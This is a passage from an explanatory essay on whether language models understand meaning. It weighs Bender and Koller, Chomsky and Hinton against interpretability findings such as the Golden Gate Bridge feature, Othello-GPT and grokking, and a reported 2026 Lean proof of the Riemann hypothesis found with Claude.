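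The definition has survived better, partly because Bender and Koller limited its scope. They accept that a system could learn some meaning if its training linked text to something else, such as photographs or signs that a conversation had succeeded. But they argue that a model trained only on all the Java code on GitHub could not learn what the programs do, because the code doesn't include the results of running it. Colleagues objected that programmers also publish unit tests, which specify what code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner able to recognise and interpret such tests would have partial access to meaning.

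By this standard, the argument no longer fits the main chatbots very well. Developers have trained many of them on images together with text, and with rewards that depend on whether a program ran correctly or a person liked an answer. Whether such signals are rich enough is an open question. Bender and Koller cite evidence that children need more than exposure to a language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when the speaker was in the room but not from a recording. Toddlers learn words best when they and an adult are paying attention to the same thing. This evidence shows how children learn, but it doesn't rule out other ways of learning.

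Better performance also need not count against the definition. When Bender and Koller considered programs that learn to translate without any examples of translations, they acknowledged that high accuracy would seem to contradict them. They offered the alternative conclusion that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender of the definition could say the same about any other task, so a test score would not change their view. The disagreement with Hinton is then about whether "understand" refers to an internal process or to a connection with the world.

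In a later article in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says that grouping protein folding, chess, translation and text generation creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. That is fair for protein folding, which has its own specialised systems, but less convincing for translation, since a single chatbot now translates, writes programs and answers questions.

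Her article also separates three meanings of "generalisation": a system may work on data its developers held back, one type of algorithm may suit many kinds of data, or a system may learn as flexibly as a person does. A network that predicts "chips" after "haddock and" generalises only in the first sense, so it is not evidence of human-like learning.

### Chomsky and the explanation of human language

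Chomsky's objection to language models is partly separate from his 1950s arguments about word statistics. He wants a theory of language to explain how people acquire it. According to Buntz's summary of his view, they do so through innate structures that AI systems lack. On this view, a program could write perfect English and still explain nothing about the human ability, much as a pocket calculator gives correct sums without showing how children learn arithmetic.

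Hinton replied in the Hobart lecture that Chomsky concentrated on syntax and never had a theory of meaning. He compared this to studying cars by asking why none has five wheels rather than why pressing the accelerator makes them go faster. To the charge that language models are a mere statistical trick, he answered that a trick "doesn't quite explain how they can answer any question".

That answers the charge of trickery well, but it doesn't provide the explanation requested. A system could answer any question using methods no person uses. Large models also train on trillions of tokens, far more language than a child hears, so their success can't show that a child could learn the same things from their own experience without innate help.

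Hinton's claim that the models are the best theory of human understanding faces a similar problem. Michaelov and Levy found that networks that are very good at predicting the next word are worse at predicting how long people take to read it. Reading time is only one measure, but the finding suggests that a model can become better at language while becoming less like a human reader.

### Three levels of understanding

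Beckmann and Queloz try to make the question easier to investigate. They start from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark about a kind of understanding that consists in "seeing connections", and they look for such connections inside networks. They distinguish three levels of understanding: of a concept, of the state of the world, and of a principle.

On their account, a network understands a concept if it connects the many ways the same thing can appear. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers at Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites the numbers in one layer as a combination of a few features from a very long list. The bridge feature became active for the bridge's name, descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF", text about it in several languages, and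 photographs. It reached its highest values only for this bridge, not for bridges or landmarks in general.

When the researchers also turned the feature up, the model brought almost every conversation round to the bridge. When someone asked which food at McDonald's had the most calories, it named the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the model uses the feature and that the extra network did not just happen to detect a pattern. The check matters because sparse autoencoders are not fully reliable. Beckmann and Queloz cite work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in networks with random parameters.

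An n-gram table would have unconnected entries for the bridge's name and for a description of it in another language. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not pick out what a word refers to, but a model with a feature that responds the same way to the bridge's name and to its picture has linked at least one word to something that isn't a word. It could do so because its training included images, which is the kind of exception they allowed for.

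Understanding the state of the world means connecting concepts as they are connected in reality. Some of these connections are fixed. When the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active, parameters in later steps can activate features for San Francisco and for 1937, when the bridge opened. Other connections change as events unfold, and the best evidence that a model can track these comes from a small transformer called Othello-GPT.

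In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs and flipping any opposing discs they trap. Researchers trained Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, such as "E3, D3, C5". They never gave it the board or the rules. They then trained 64 simple classifiers, one for each square, to identify from the network's internal numbers whether the square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held one of the opponent's. The classifiers were right almost every time. When the researchers changed the numbers to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board.

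One of the researchers, Kenneth Li, compared this to a crow that listens through a window while two people call out their moves, and then begins to call out legal moves itself. Someone finds seeds on the crow's perch, laid out like the discs on the board, and rearranges them. The crow then calls a move that fits the new arrangement.

Like the octopus, the crow has access only to messages, but it has worked out the situation that the messages are about. This is evidence against the idea that a next-token predictor can learn only which symbols follow which. It does not refute Bender and Koller, though, because the whole Othello board can be recovered from the list of moves, while a conversation about coconuts leaves out most of what there is to know about them.

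### From a table of sums to a rule

Understanding a principle means replacing many separate facts with a rule that produces them. The evidence comes from a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a 113-hour clock. Sums start again from 0 at 113, so 55 + 71 is 13 instead of 126.

The researchers kept some of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions out of training. A table of the training examples would be useless for those. If the table lacked "55 + 71 =", backing off to "71 =" would give no clue to the answer, because any of the 113 answers can follow it.

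At first the network behaved like such a table. It soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new questions rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". It happened only when training also penalised large parameters, a penalty that favours simple solutions over memorised lists.

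The researchers then worked out the method. The network treats each number as a rotation around a circle, so that adding two numbers means making one rotation after the other, and a full turn leads back to 0. It uses several circles that turn at different speeds. In simplified form, its score for each possible answer c to the question a + b is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum runs over the speeds k. The cosine is 1 when the rotation for c cancels the other two exactly, and smaller otherwise. Here are the scores of three possible answers to 55 + 71, with three speeds chosen for illustration:

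| Answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 25 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 2.17 |
| 69 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

The slowest circle gives 13 and 14 nearly the same score. The double-speed circle also gives a high score to 69, which is about half a turn away on the slowest circle. Only the right answer scores highly on every circle. The actual network used five speeds.

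Switching off parts of the network at different stages of training showed that this method had been forming gradually while the memorised answers still dominated, so for a time the network contained both a lookup table and a rule. The sharp improvement came when the penalty on large parameters removed the memorised answers.

This is the clearest case of a network that stopped relying on stored examples, but the network was tiny and learned only this task. General-purpose language models add numbers in a messier way.

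### Many rough rules at once

Beckmann and Queloz call language models "strange minds" because they usually solve a problem by several methods at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 roughly estimated that the sum is near 92 and separately calculated its last digits. Neither method is enough alone, but together they give 95. When the question was which sport Michael Jordan plays, the words "plays" and "sport" raised the probability of sports in general, while a separate route led from Jordan's name to basketball.

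According to preliminary work, even Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board seems to come from many local rules. Some apply only to one square and its neighbours, so the network may have learned the same regularity separately for different parts of the board. It also assigns higher probability to certain moves late in the game just because they are common then.

In a language model, rough rules of thumb can override a correct rule. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies in which parts of a model correctly processed the logical form of an argument. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were implausible, because other parts responded to the content. People make the same mistake, but they can learn to set the content aside and apply the rule.

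Philosophers of science have often held that deep understanding means explaining a great deal with a few principles, and some critics think that a large collection of rough rules doesn't qualify. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because they can keep only a little in mind at once, whereas a network can apply thousands of rules together. They admit that this makes its understanding very unlike a person's, and they would rather study how the models work than argue over whether they understand, yes or no.

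The reply is reasonable, but simple principles also have a practical advantage because they tend to hold in unfamiliar cases. A rule for one corner of the Othello board is useless in another corner. Unlike a phrase table, rough rules for addition do work for sums a model has never seen. Researchers have to test for each kind of problem how far such rules extend beyond familiar cases.

Their three levels also don't fully resolve the disagreement with Bender and Koller. Beckmann and Queloz look for internal structures that serve the same function as human understanding, while Bender and Koller ask whether words are connected to what people mean by them, so a network could meet one criterion without meeting the other.

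### A proof that was in no corpus

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A 76,000-line version was released on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed that it was also correct in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

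Claude cannot have retrieved this proof from its training text, because mathematicians had looked for one for more than 160 years without success. Every proof, including those people write, recombines known steps, so a defender of the "stitching" picture could say that this one does too. The difficulty is finding a combination that works, and counting which steps usually follow which would not be enough to find it.

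The proof also avoids a weakness of most evidence from conversation. When A accepted the octopus's reply about the catapult, it was A who made sense of it. A proof checker doesn't fill in meaning this way, so it rejects an invalid step even if it resembles a valid one.

The achievement should be credited to the model with some caution. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). With a checker, a system can also retry a step until a version passes, so a correct proof doesn't show that the model understood why each step was right.

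The proof is strong evidence of mathematical understanding by Hinton's definition, or by Beckmann and Queloz's standard of grasping connections, but it does not settle the dispute with Bender and Koller. The validity of a Lean proof depends entirely on its form, so a system with access only to symbols could in principle produce one. Proof checking also gives a learner something besides text, much like the unit tests that Bender and Koller accepted as partial access to the meaning of Java. A system might therefore learn what mathematical statements mean from whether its proofs succeed, and still be unable to recognize a physical object such as a coconut.
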